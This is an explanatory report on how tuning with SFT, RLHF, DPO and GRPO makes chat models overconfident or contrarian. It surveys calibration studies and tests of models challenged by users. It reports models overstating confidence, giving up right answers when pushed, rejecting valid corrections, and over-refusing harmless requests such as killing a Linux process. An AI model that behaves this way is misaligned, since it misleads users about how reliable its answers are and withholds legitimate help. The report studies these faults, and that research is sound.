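# Why tuned chat models are overconfident and contrarian: the training objective or the training method

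## The question, and how a chat model is tuned

A chat model begins as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of text. A developer then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. This step, called tuning or post-training, produces a tuned model, and almost every assistant the public uses is one. Tuned models often overstate how certain they are, and they sometimes reject a correction that is right. Researchers disagree about why. The cause could be the objective, which is the target the model is trained towards, or the training method, which is the procedure for moving the model towards that target. Developers would need different data or a different reward to fix the objective, but they could fix the method by repairing the algorithm and keeping the reward.

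An invented exchange shows both faults. A user asks in which month the Earth comes closest to the Sun. The model answers that it is July and that there is no doubt about it. The user points out that the closest approach falls in early January. The model replies that this is a common misconception, that the heat of summer settles the matter, and that the answer is definitely July. The user was right: the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, and distance has little to do with them. The first reply is overconfident. The second is contrarian, meaning that the model disagrees with the user although the evidence favours the user. (The opposite failing, sycophancy, would have the model drop a right answer merely because the user objected.)

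That exchange could have several different causes. The July error might come from the web text the base model was trained on. The example conversations used in tuning might have contained only confident answers, or human judges might have preferred confident answers to hedged ones. Or none of these was at fault, and the tuning algorithm pushed the model further than its reward warranted. We can't tell these causes apart without knowing what each stage of tuning scores and how it changes the model.

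### Prediction, then imitation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In training on raw text, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The training program calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would alter the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over a very large body of text.

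*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that minimising this loss brings the model's distribution over text as close as possible to that of the training text. The best possible base model therefore assigns probabilities that match the frequencies in that text. If a passage continues one way seven times in ten, the model gives that continuation a probability of 0.7. This is useful to anyone who cares about honest uncertainty, but it does not make the model an assistant. The paper calls the gap an "objective mismatch", because the model is trained to capture the statistics of language but the user wants a task done. In an example from Lambert's textbook on tuning, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model asked for the capital of France may carry on with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as though completing a quiz.

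Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The loss function is the same as before, but the data and some practical settings change. The program computes the loss only on the answer's tokens, so the model learns to write replies and not questions, and the step size is typically ten to a hundred times smaller than in the original training. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 that set the pattern for the field, used about 10,000 examples at this stage. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other tuned models such as GPT-4o. The model learns the manner of the answers as well as their content. If no answer contains an admission of ignorance, a model that imitates them perfectly will never produce one.

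### Learning from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. The next stage uses such judgements. For a given prompt, the developer shows human judges (or, increasingly, another AI model) two answers and records which one they prefer. A reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single number, then learns to score answers so that the preferred one comes out higher. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

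P(first answer preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

In this formula, r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A response that scores 2 points higher than the other has a predicted probability of about 88% of being preferred. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the judges' choice. This training changes only the reward model's weights.

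The chat model's own weights move in the step after that, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes well-scored answers more likely. Left unchecked, this would drive the model towards whatever odd text happens to fool the reward model, so the objective includes a penalty for straying:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

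The symbol x stands for a prompt and y for an answer. The policy π is the model under training, which gives each possible answer a probability. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over prompts from the training set and answers that π generates. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the product of SFT. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours answers that are unlikely under π_ref. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

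Unusually for machine learning, this objective has a best solution that one can write down:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Lambert gives the full proof. For each prompt, the objective can be rearranged into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are identical, so the objective is highest only when π = π*.

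The formula can make a model more likely to give confident replies. Suppose the reference model has two replies to a question, identical in substance, and gives the hedged one with probability 0.6 and the flat one with probability 0.4. Suppose also that the reward model scores the flat reply one point higher. The optimal policy then gives the flat reply 64% of the time with β at 1, and 97% of the time with β at 0.25. This shift comes from the objective itself, not from a failure of the training algorithm. The formula also keeps π_ref as a factor, so habits from SFT remain unless the reward works against them, and an answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward.

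### Three ways to climb, and a way round

Developers can't compute π* directly from its formula, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so training algorithms work from samples. Three common ones, PPO, RLOO and GRPO, share the same basic steps. The model writes an answer, and the algorithm estimates its advantage, meaning how much better it scored than expected. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make that answer's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. The three differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score.

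Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict, at each token, the reward still to come. It also limits each update by excluding any token whose probability has already moved more than a set fraction (say, 20%) in the desired direction since the model wrote the answer. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) drops the second network. The model instead writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is compared with the average reward of the others. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also compares answers within a group, but subtracts the whole group's average reward from each answer's reward and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread.

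When one of four answers earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0, RLOO gives the good answer an advantage of 1 and each bad one −0.33, while GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. If two of the four earn 1, RLOO gives ±0.67 and GRPO ±1. Compared with RLOO, GRPO's division therefore puts extra weight on questions where nearly all the answers earned the same reward, rather than rescaling every advantage by the same constant.

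Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both the sampling and the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for π* and solved it for the reward, which gives r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z(x). The awkward Z(x) is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a reward difference expressed entirely in the probabilities of two language models. They put this into the loss that would otherwise train a reward model:

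loss = −log σ( β·log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β·log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] )

Here y_c is the chosen answer and y_r is the rejected one. Each training step raises the probability of y_c relative to y_r, and the step is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. The original form of DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas the three reinforcement-learning algorithms keep sampling new answers from the model as it changes.

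Most recent recipes add reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where a program replaces the reward model. The program compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs the code. Tülu 3 added a small stage of this kind after training on about a million preference pairs. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used far more of it, followed by another round of SFT and a final mixed stage with both kinds of reward. The algorithms are familiar, but Lambert notes that many developers switch off the KL penalty at this point. This changes the objective, because with β at zero nothing in the score keeps the model close to its earlier distribution. Some 2026 recipes go on to train separate specialists, then teach a single final model to match them all on text that the final model writes.

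### Telling the objective from the method

In this report, the objective is the data, the scoring rule and any penalty, which together determine the best possible model. This is stricter than common usage, where "objective" can mean a general aim such as helpfulness or whatever loss appears in the code, and it makes the question answerable. The method is how training moves the weights towards that model, including the sampling, the estimate of the advantage, any normalisation or clipping, and the point at which the developer stops. Two procedures share an objective if, with the same data, they have the same best model. "Best" here means best with unlimited data of that kind and a network able to represent any distribution, because otherwise every practical shortfall would count as a difference in objective.

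SFT and DPO clearly fail the test, because their best models match only by coincidence. When SFT is trained on only the chosen answers from a set of comparisons, its best model reproduces those answers as often as they occur in the data. DPO's best model is the reference policy reweighted by the preferences.

PPO and DPO pass it in theory. Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective" as RLHF, and Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that the two reach equally good policies when data are unlimited and both the reward model and the chat model are expressive enough. If the chat model's network cannot represent the optimal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If the reward model is the weak part, DPO has the advantage. That second case is plausible in practice, since InstructGPT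 paired a reward model of 6 billion weights with a chat model of 175 billion. The methods can also differ when data are limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only a few of many features, and DPO needs far more comparisons than a two-stage learner to recover it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, go further and argue that DPO and RLHF share an objective only if the reference model is good enough. A reference model may give the rejected answer so much more probability than the preferred one that even the RLHF optimum, held back by the KL penalty, still ranks the rejected answer higher. That can happen, but with unlimited comparisons, DPO's loss is lowest exactly where the model's log-ratios reproduce the true reward difference. This is also the RLHF optimum, even when it ranks the answers wrongly. So their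 condition seems to determine whether the shared optimum is good, not whether the two methods share it. Their warning about actual training runs is harder to dismiss. They show that DPO's updates weaken as the gap over the reference model grows, so a run can stall with the rejected answer still ranked higher even as its loss falls.

GRPO and RLOO are hard to classify. Their designers meant both to pursue whatever reward they receive, and Lambert shows that GRPO's advantage equals RLOO's up to a constant factor if GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) finds that GRPO as written converges to a different policy from π*, both because of the division and because its penalty term in effect measures the KL divergence in the reverse direction. Correcting both restores the RLHF optimum. Read literally, the strict test therefore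 gives GRPO its own objective. It makes more sense to class the division as part of the method, since it was introduced to estimate advantages and leaves the reward unchanged. But it still changes the policy that training reaches, and *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) traces overconfident predictions to it, though *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that the distortion can also run the other way.

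### Why before and after is not enough

Comparing a base model's answers with those of its tuned version can show that tuning changed something, but not whether the objective or the method was responsible, because both changed at once. The base model learned to match the frequencies of web text by imitation. The tuned model was then trained to imitate chosen answers, to maximize a learned reward under a penalty, and perhaps to maximize a reward from a program that checks answers, without a penalty. The update rule also changed. If the tuned model is more certain, that may be because the best model under the new objective is more certain, as in the example of the hedged and flat replies. Or the best model may be only modestly confident, and training may have overshot it or stalled at a poor solution.

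Even comparing models before and after a single stage has this problem, because moving from an SFT model to its PPO-trained successor introduces a reward, a penalty, an advantage estimate and a clipping rule together. Isolating the method requires changing the algorithm while holding the data, reward and penalty fixed. *Back to Basics* (2024) did this for answer quality and found that plain REINFORCE, the simpler ancestor of RLOO, beat PPO by between 3.2% and 20.3% in win rate. Algorithms with the same objective can evidently produce different results in practice, but win rates do not measure whether they also differ in confidence.

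In *Over Optimization*, Lambert leaves open which training errors cause the familiar failures of chat models. The reward model may be unable to fit people's preferences, it may overfit those it was trained on, or the optimisation of the chat model may itself go wrong. It is easy to blame the training method too quickly for overconfidence, as critics did for another failure. When some 2023 models refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, critics put this down to "too much RLHF". Lambert thinks it inaccurate to blame the training methods, because the developers' data-collection guidelines had set the balance between caution and usefulness, and the instructions given to the deployed model also played a part.

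### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Bereket and Leskovec, for instance, use ten groups.

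Suppose a model gives ten answers, stating 90% confidence on six and 50% on the other four. If three of the six and two of the four are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 40 percentage points and zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.24. If the model had instead stated 50% on all ten, its ECE would be zero, because five of the ten are right, but its confidence would not help a user tell which five. A low ECE therefore does not mean that confidence is informative. Overconfidence cannot be inferred from a high ECE alone, because ECE also rises when a model is right more often than its stated confidence implies.

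A model's confidence can mean either its verbalised confidence or its token probability. Verbalised confidence is what the text states, as a percentage or in words such as "definitely". Token probability is the number the network assigns internally to its answer before any word appears. In the exchange about the Sun, the network might have given "July" a probability of 0.55 and "January" 0.40, close to a toss-up, and then written that there was no doubt. Token probability is easiest to interpret when the answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test. It is harder to interpret for longer answers, because the probability is spread over many wordings of the same claim.

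Tuning affects a model's stated confidence and its output probabilities by different routes. A reward model scores text, so it can directly favour or punish the word "definitely", but it has no access to the probabilities behind that word. Those probabilities still shift, because the factor exp(r/β) reweights every answer, whether or not anyone meant to change the model's certainty. A single token can involve both. In an artificial task that Bereket and Leskovec built, the model's whole output is one token that stands for a percentage. The percentage is the stated confidence, and the network also has a probability of choosing that token over the 98 others, so a model could be almost sure to write "50%".

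## How tuning changes a model's confidence

The best-known evidence that tuning worsens calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer letter. The charts group these probabilities into bins and plot the share of correct answers in each. The base model's points follow the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy, but the tuned model's points are well away from it.

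On the multiple-choice exams elsewhere in the report, the base and tuned versions of GPT-4 scored about equally well on average, so tuning seems to have changed the probabilities far more than the answers. Outsiders can't tell which step was responsible because OpenAI withheld the data and the training method. The charts also show only token probabilities, not how sure GPT-4 would have said it was.

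Results from open models match the charts. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) shows marked overconfidence in a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned with DPO. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models, including ones with under a billion weights, are calibrated even over the meanings of whole answers, and that tuning can break this calibration too.

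### A repair with one number

A year before the GPT-4 report, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran a small experiment at Anthropic that bears on what happened to the lost calibration. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, they found that a model tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless had badly miscalibrated token probabilities, and they then changed only the temperature.

Temperature controls how sharply a model's probabilities favour its leading option. Applying a temperature T means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Values above 1 flatten the distribution. Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of 2.5, which largely repaired their model's calibration on three different evaluations. At that setting, a model that gave 97% to one letter and 1% to each of the other three would instead give 68% to the first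 and about 11% to each of the others.

A temperature applies the same rule to every question and never changes which option comes first, so it can't add information about which answers are likely to be right. If the tuned model had given its top option 97% every time, the adjustment would have turned every 97% into 68%, which would have been just as useless for telling good answers from bad. Instead, accuracy rose with the adjusted confidence, roughly as it should, so the differences between questions must have survived tuning, compressed into a narrow range near certainty. For example, the same temperature lowers a top option at 99.7%, with 0.1% on each alternative, to 84%. That answer and the one at 97% were less than three points apart before the adjustment and are 16 points apart after it. On this evidence, tuning exaggerated the model's confidence but preserved information about how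 likely each answer was to be right.

This result came from one model, in what Kadavath and colleagues called "a quick experiment". They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no temperature could correct. A single temperature also turned out to be a rough fix. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that the shift in calibration after RLHF varies, and they trained a small add-on to predict a separate temperature for each token. It improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

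Adjusting the temperature does not fix verbalised confidence either. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tried the highest available temperatures and found that models were still more likely to use phrases that strengthen a claim than phrases that weaken it. This is expected because temperature does not change the ranking of possible next words, so if "certainly" is more likely than "perhaps", it stays more likely at any setting.

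### Base and tuned models side by side

The GPT-4 charts don't show whether tuned models are miscalibrated in general or only when they are addressed as chat assistants. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested both possibilities on six open base models and their tuned versions. Each base model was given a plain prompt, and each tuned model was tested once with the same plain prompt and once with its chat template, the formatting that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. All the questions came from MMLU. The table gives ECE in percentage points, first from the probabilities of the four answer letters and then from the confidence percentages the models stated when asked.

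| Model | Letters: base | Letters: tuned, plain prompt | Letters: tuned, chat | Stated %: base | Stated %: tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 34.8 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 17.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 40.4 | 67.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 45.6 | 71.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 52.1 | 67.7 |

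Tuning caused most of the increase in the token probabilities' calibration error. Their average ECE rose from 6.2 in the base models to 19.3 after tuning, then to 22.0 with the chat template. The template accounts for about half the total rise in Llama 3.1 8B but almost none of it in Qwen3 4B. Accuracy still improved slightly, by 3.7 points with tuning and another 1.1 with the template.

The stated percentages were poor even before tuning, partly because of how Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for them. They prompted the model for its confidence in each of the four options in turn, so the right reply was a low number for three of them. A model that gives 80% for every option therefore scores very badly.

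A second study, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026), measured confidence only in the answer the model had picked. It compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the school science questions of ARC-Easy, and 1,200 questions from CommonsenseQA. The ECE of the token probabilities was higher in the tuned version for all nine combinations of model and test. The smallest rise was half a point, for Llama on ARC-Easy, and the largest was from 1.2 to 22.3, for Mistral on MMLU. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and found that its calibration error rose with tuning, though the levels differ because the studies calculated it differently.

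Verbalised confidence also rose in all nine combinations, yet its ECE fell in six of them because the base models had mostly been underconfident. On ARC-Easy, the base version of Llama was right 82% of the time but stated 49% confidence on average. Tuning left its accuracy unchanged and raised its stated confidence to 90%, which cut its ECE from 33.0 to 8.5. On MMLU, the same model's average confidence went from 16 points below its accuracy to 23 points above it, and its ECE rose. Average stated confidence exceeded accuracy in only one of the nine combinations before tuning but in six after it. The other three all involve Qwen, whose tuned version still stated 39% confidence on CommonsenseQA while getting 82.5% right.

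The two studies conflict less than their ECE figures suggest. Tuning raised stated confidence in both. This makes confidence less accurate when the questions are about all four options, since only a quarter of those are correct. When the questions are about the model's own choice, which was right in 57–85% of cases, raising confidence makes it more accurate until it exceeds the model's actual success rate. The base models' low figures are also somewhat suspect, because nobody had trained those models to answer a question about their own confidence. The firmer result is that tuned models state more confidence. Whether this makes their statements less accurate depends on how confident they were before tuning and on what the experimenter asks.

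### The same answer in two turns

Kadavath and colleagues noted that a plain language model has no explicit way to distinguish its own words from text that someone else supplied. A chat template provides one, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether it affects confidence. They showed each tuned model a question and an answer, placing the answer either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They measured confidence in three ways: as a stated percentage, as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and as the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was right. The third measure is a token probability, but it applies to a judgement about the answer rather than to the answer itself.

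All six models were more confident in answers from the assistant's turn than in answers from the user's, by all three measures. The average difference was 15.8 points for the probability of "true", 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for the phrases. The effect was usually smaller but still present on school arithmetic, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it too, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Sycophancy can't explain this, because it would presumably make models more confident in the user's answers.

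Confidence was too high in both the assistant's turn and the user's turn. The confidence figures for four mutually exclusive options should total 100%, but they totaled between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn, depending on the measure, and between 135% and 243% in the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the difference an "ownership bias" and recommend moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking how sure it is. This works better for the confidence a model states than for the probability it assigns to "true". With confidence phrases, average ECE fell from 50.1 to 24.0, below the base models' 34.0. With stated percentages, it fell from 60.8 to 42.9, close to the base models' 39.3. For the probability of "true", it fell from 28.8 to 19.0, only about halfway to the base models' 9.6.

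"Ownership" may be too strong a word for what the main test measures. The experimenters inserted all four options, including answers the model would never have chosen, so the models were often rating text that was only labeled as their own. In the versions that asked for a percentage or a phrase, one prompt also referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer", so the wording changed along with the position. Still, how likely a model is to endorse an answer evidently depends on whose turn contains it, which matters when a user offers a correction.

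### When the answer is a program

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, compared base and tuned versions of two code models, OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, on the 378 introductory programming tasks of MBPP+. They ran each program against tests and used the average probability of its tokens as the model's confidence. A program can be hundreds of tokens long, and it can fail even if each token was a likely continuation of the last.

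Tuning made both models more confident in programs that failed. OpenCoder's average confidence in its failures rose from 86.9% to 92.2%. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested whether confidence still distinguished good programs from bad by calculating the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen passing program has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failing one. Random guessing would give 0.5. OpenCoder's AUC barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.51. DeepSeek-Coder's rose from 0.44 to 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21 for the increase. Before tuning, DeepSeek-Coder had been slightly more confident in failing programs than in passing ones. After tuning, its confidence was a better guide to which programs would pass, even though its confidence in failures had also risen.

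Confidence was still a poor guide, and here rescaling doesn't help much. Rathnasuriya and Yang fitted a curve that converts a tuned model's confidence into a chance of passing. They judged the result by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. For CodeLlama, another code model, rescaling cut the score from 0.459 to 0.248. But CodeLlama passed 46% of the tasks, and predicting 46% for every program would also have scored 0.248. The rescaled confidence was right on average but gave almost no information about which programs would pass.

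This limits how far the 2022 temperature repair generalises. Rescaling can recover distinctions between correct and incorrect answers only if the probabilities still contain them. The probabilities of lettered answers did, but those of whole programs hardly did even in the base models, so tuning can't have removed much. Some of the missing information may be in the models' internal states, where Rathnasuriya and Yang, in an exploratory analysis, found differences between passing and failing programs that the output probabilities did not reflect.

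### Frontier models in 2026

Outsiders can't run these before-and-after comparisons on the leading closed models, because developers keep the base versions private and often withhold token probabilities too. They can still test verbalised confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticises the field for generally not measuring calibration when it evaluates models.

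The longest public record comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions on which models must state their confidence. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that models got under 10% right when the benchmark appeared, with calibration errors above 80%. The error is a root-mean-square version of ECE, which weighs large gaps more heavily. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's figures for February 2026, when the error was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6.

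Much of that improvement could come from knowing more answers. A model that claimed 96% confidence on every question would have an error of 86 points if it got 10% right, but 50 points if it got 46% right, as Gemini did. Claude's case looks different because it got 34% right with an error of 46 points, so its average stated confidence can't have been above about 80%. The test is also tilted towards overconfidence, since its makers accepted only questions that several leading models had already got wrong.

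The best models do much better on questions that were not selected in this way. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Claude was underconfident in all four categories. Five models did worse than someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's newest models.

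Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, also found differences between developers, using a chart-reading quiz of 34 questions, each in three variants. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98% confidence on average and got 97% right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also got 97% right but stated only 89% confidence, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 98% and got 84% right. With so few questions, only the larger gaps are meaningful.

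Overconfidence is most extreme when a model predicts what it will be able to do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, then try to settle them. On the 87 that survived an audit, it estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average but solved only nine (10.3%), giving an ECE of 51 points. It was much better at ranking the conjectures than at estimating its chances, with an AUC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 it rated at 75% or higher but only five of the other 70. Selection explains some of the overconfidence, because a list of problems a model thinks it can solve will contain many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

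Models have also made underconfident forecasts. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes a Claude Opus 4.6 agent forecasting whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent estimated 1.34 million from the primary turnout and the historical ratio, but it called the ratio unstable and gave a probability of 25%. More than two million people voted. The case comes from an audit of the agent's 130 worst forecasts, so it shows that underconfidence occurs but not that it is typical. In the same audit, the agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8% by the end of the year, but the peso fell by about 5%.

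The problem with verbalised confidence has shrunk in some models and on some tasks. The best models match a careful person on ordinary questions and may even be too cautious, but a model can still be tens of points too confident on questions near the limit of its ability. There is no comparable sign of progress in token probabilities. Among the pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, tuning raised the error more in Qwen3 and Gemma 3, both released in 2025, than in Llama 3.1 models of similar size from 2024.

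## Contrarian replies, and whether they share a cause with overconfidence

The claim that tuning makes models contrarian rests on much thinner evidence than the claim that it makes them overconfident. Part of the trouble is the word "stubborn", which people apply to any model that won't change its answer, including one that is right. When a user disputes an answer, the user may be right or wrong, and the model may yield or hold. That gives four cases:

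| | Model yields | Model holds |
|---|---|---|
| **User is right** | Correction: the model drops a wrong answer | Contrarian: the model keeps a wrong answer |
| **User is wrong** | Sycophancy: the model drops a right answer | Firmness: the model keeps a right answer |

A model is contrarian only when it keeps its answer against a user who is right. A study that challenges only correct answers can't detect this, because the user is always wrong. Accurate models also have few chances to be contrarian. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and never changes an answer is contrarian in all ten cases where it can be.

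The table sorts replies by who turns out to be right, information the model doesn't have when it replies. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) therefore judges a change of answer by the support available for it at the time. By that standard, a model that keeps a wrong answer is less at fault if the user merely says "you're wrong" than if the user gives good evidence.

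### Evidence that tuned models resist correction

In *Resisting Correction*, Cataneo (2026) gave 500 school-level problems from the mathematics test GSM8K to Llama-3.2-3B and its tuned version. After each answer, Cataneo inserted a hint, which was an outside estimate of the chance that the answer was right, such as 25%, and asked the model for its own confidence. When the prompt ordered the tuned model to repeat the hint, it did so exactly. When the prompt simply asked how confident it was, it stated 65% on average after a hint of 25%, and its stated confidence barely correlated with the hints. A third prompt, which asked the model to explain the hint before giving a figure, produced 42%.

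Cataneo attributes the contrarian replies to RLHF, but the comparison with the base model is weak evidence for this. Under a prompt to choose the lower of two values, the base model ignored the hints, stating 90% after hints that averaged 27%, while the tuned model complied perfectly. Which model resisted the hints therefore depended on the prompt. Cataneo says the base model did follow the hints in ordinary conversation, but the results table has no figure for that condition, which the argument needs most.

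The experiment also measures stated confidence, not whether the model changes its answer. Cataneo seems to have attached low hints to right and wrong answers alike, and a model that stays confident in a right answer isn't being contrarian. The tuned model's confidence was more accurate than the base model's, with a calibration error of 0.28 against 0.65.

An older benchmark, *RefuteBench* (Yan, Luo and Zhang, 2024), has a similar problem. It tested seven chat models of the time and called them stubborn. In the question-answering part, a simulated user rejected the model's answer and supplied a deliberately false one, such as that the actor Leonardo DiCaprio is a Syrian citizen. ChatGPT accepted 6.5% of these corrections, Mistral-7B 8%, GPT-4 83% and Claude 2 98.5%. A model that refuses such a correction belongs in the firmness cell, and the "flexible" models look more like sycophants, unless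 they took the correction as an invitation to pretend.

*RefuteBench* also included translation and email tasks, in which the user asked for a particular word or format. ChatGPT accepted 67% of the requests about translation and 92% of those about emails. Ignoring such a request is a failure to follow instructions, but usually doesn't involve a disputed fact. Models also accepted corrections and later went back to their original answers, which users could easily mistake for stubbornness. Llama-2-7B applied the user's false fact 65.5% of the time when asked again immediately, but only 11% of the time after other exchanges. Yan and colleagues describe this as forgetting, which seems right.

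A third piece of evidence is more clearly linked to tuning but less closely related to correction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave realistic moral dilemmas to people and a range of models. Most of the models were biased towards answering "no", but people were not. A model with this bias can advise against reporting a colleague and, when the question is reversed, advise against keeping quiet. The bias appeared in tuned models but not in base models, so tuning can evidently introduce this bias. Someone who phrases a plan as a question might well find such a model argumentative. However, the user in these dilemmas hasn't asserted or corrected anything, so the replies don't fit any of the four cases.

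Users have also complained that particular versions of ChatGPT argue with them, and Microsoft's Bing Chat became notorious in 2023 for insisting on the wrong year. These complaints are anecdotes. People post the exchanges that annoyed them, often without establishing who was right, and nobody counts how often a model accepts a correction without arguing.

### Evidence that they give way

Studies of models under pressure have mostly found the opposite fault, that they give in too easily. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models from 2025 the same 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning. They followed each first answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate run from the same starting point, with "You are wrong!". The percentages below, calculated from their counts, show the share of right answers each model lost and the share of wrong answers it corrected.

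| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "Are you sure?": wrong answers fixed | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 1% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 54% | 9% | 23% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 7% | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 8% | 9% | 19% | 14% |

Without giving a reason, users asked GPT-5.2 whether it was sure and told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it was wrong. GPT-5.2 dropped more than half of its right answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 71% of its right answers. Gemini 3 Pro was much less likely to drop a right answer, and it also fixed a larger share of its mistakes than any of the others, so a model can keep its right answers and still correct its wrong ones.

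The columns for wrong answers don't show whether the models were being contrarian. When the four models were told "You are wrong!" after a wrong answer, they gave another wrong answer in 243 of 294 cases, but the counts don't separate repeated mistakes from new ones. A model told only that its answer is wrong also still has to solve a problem it has just failed to solve.

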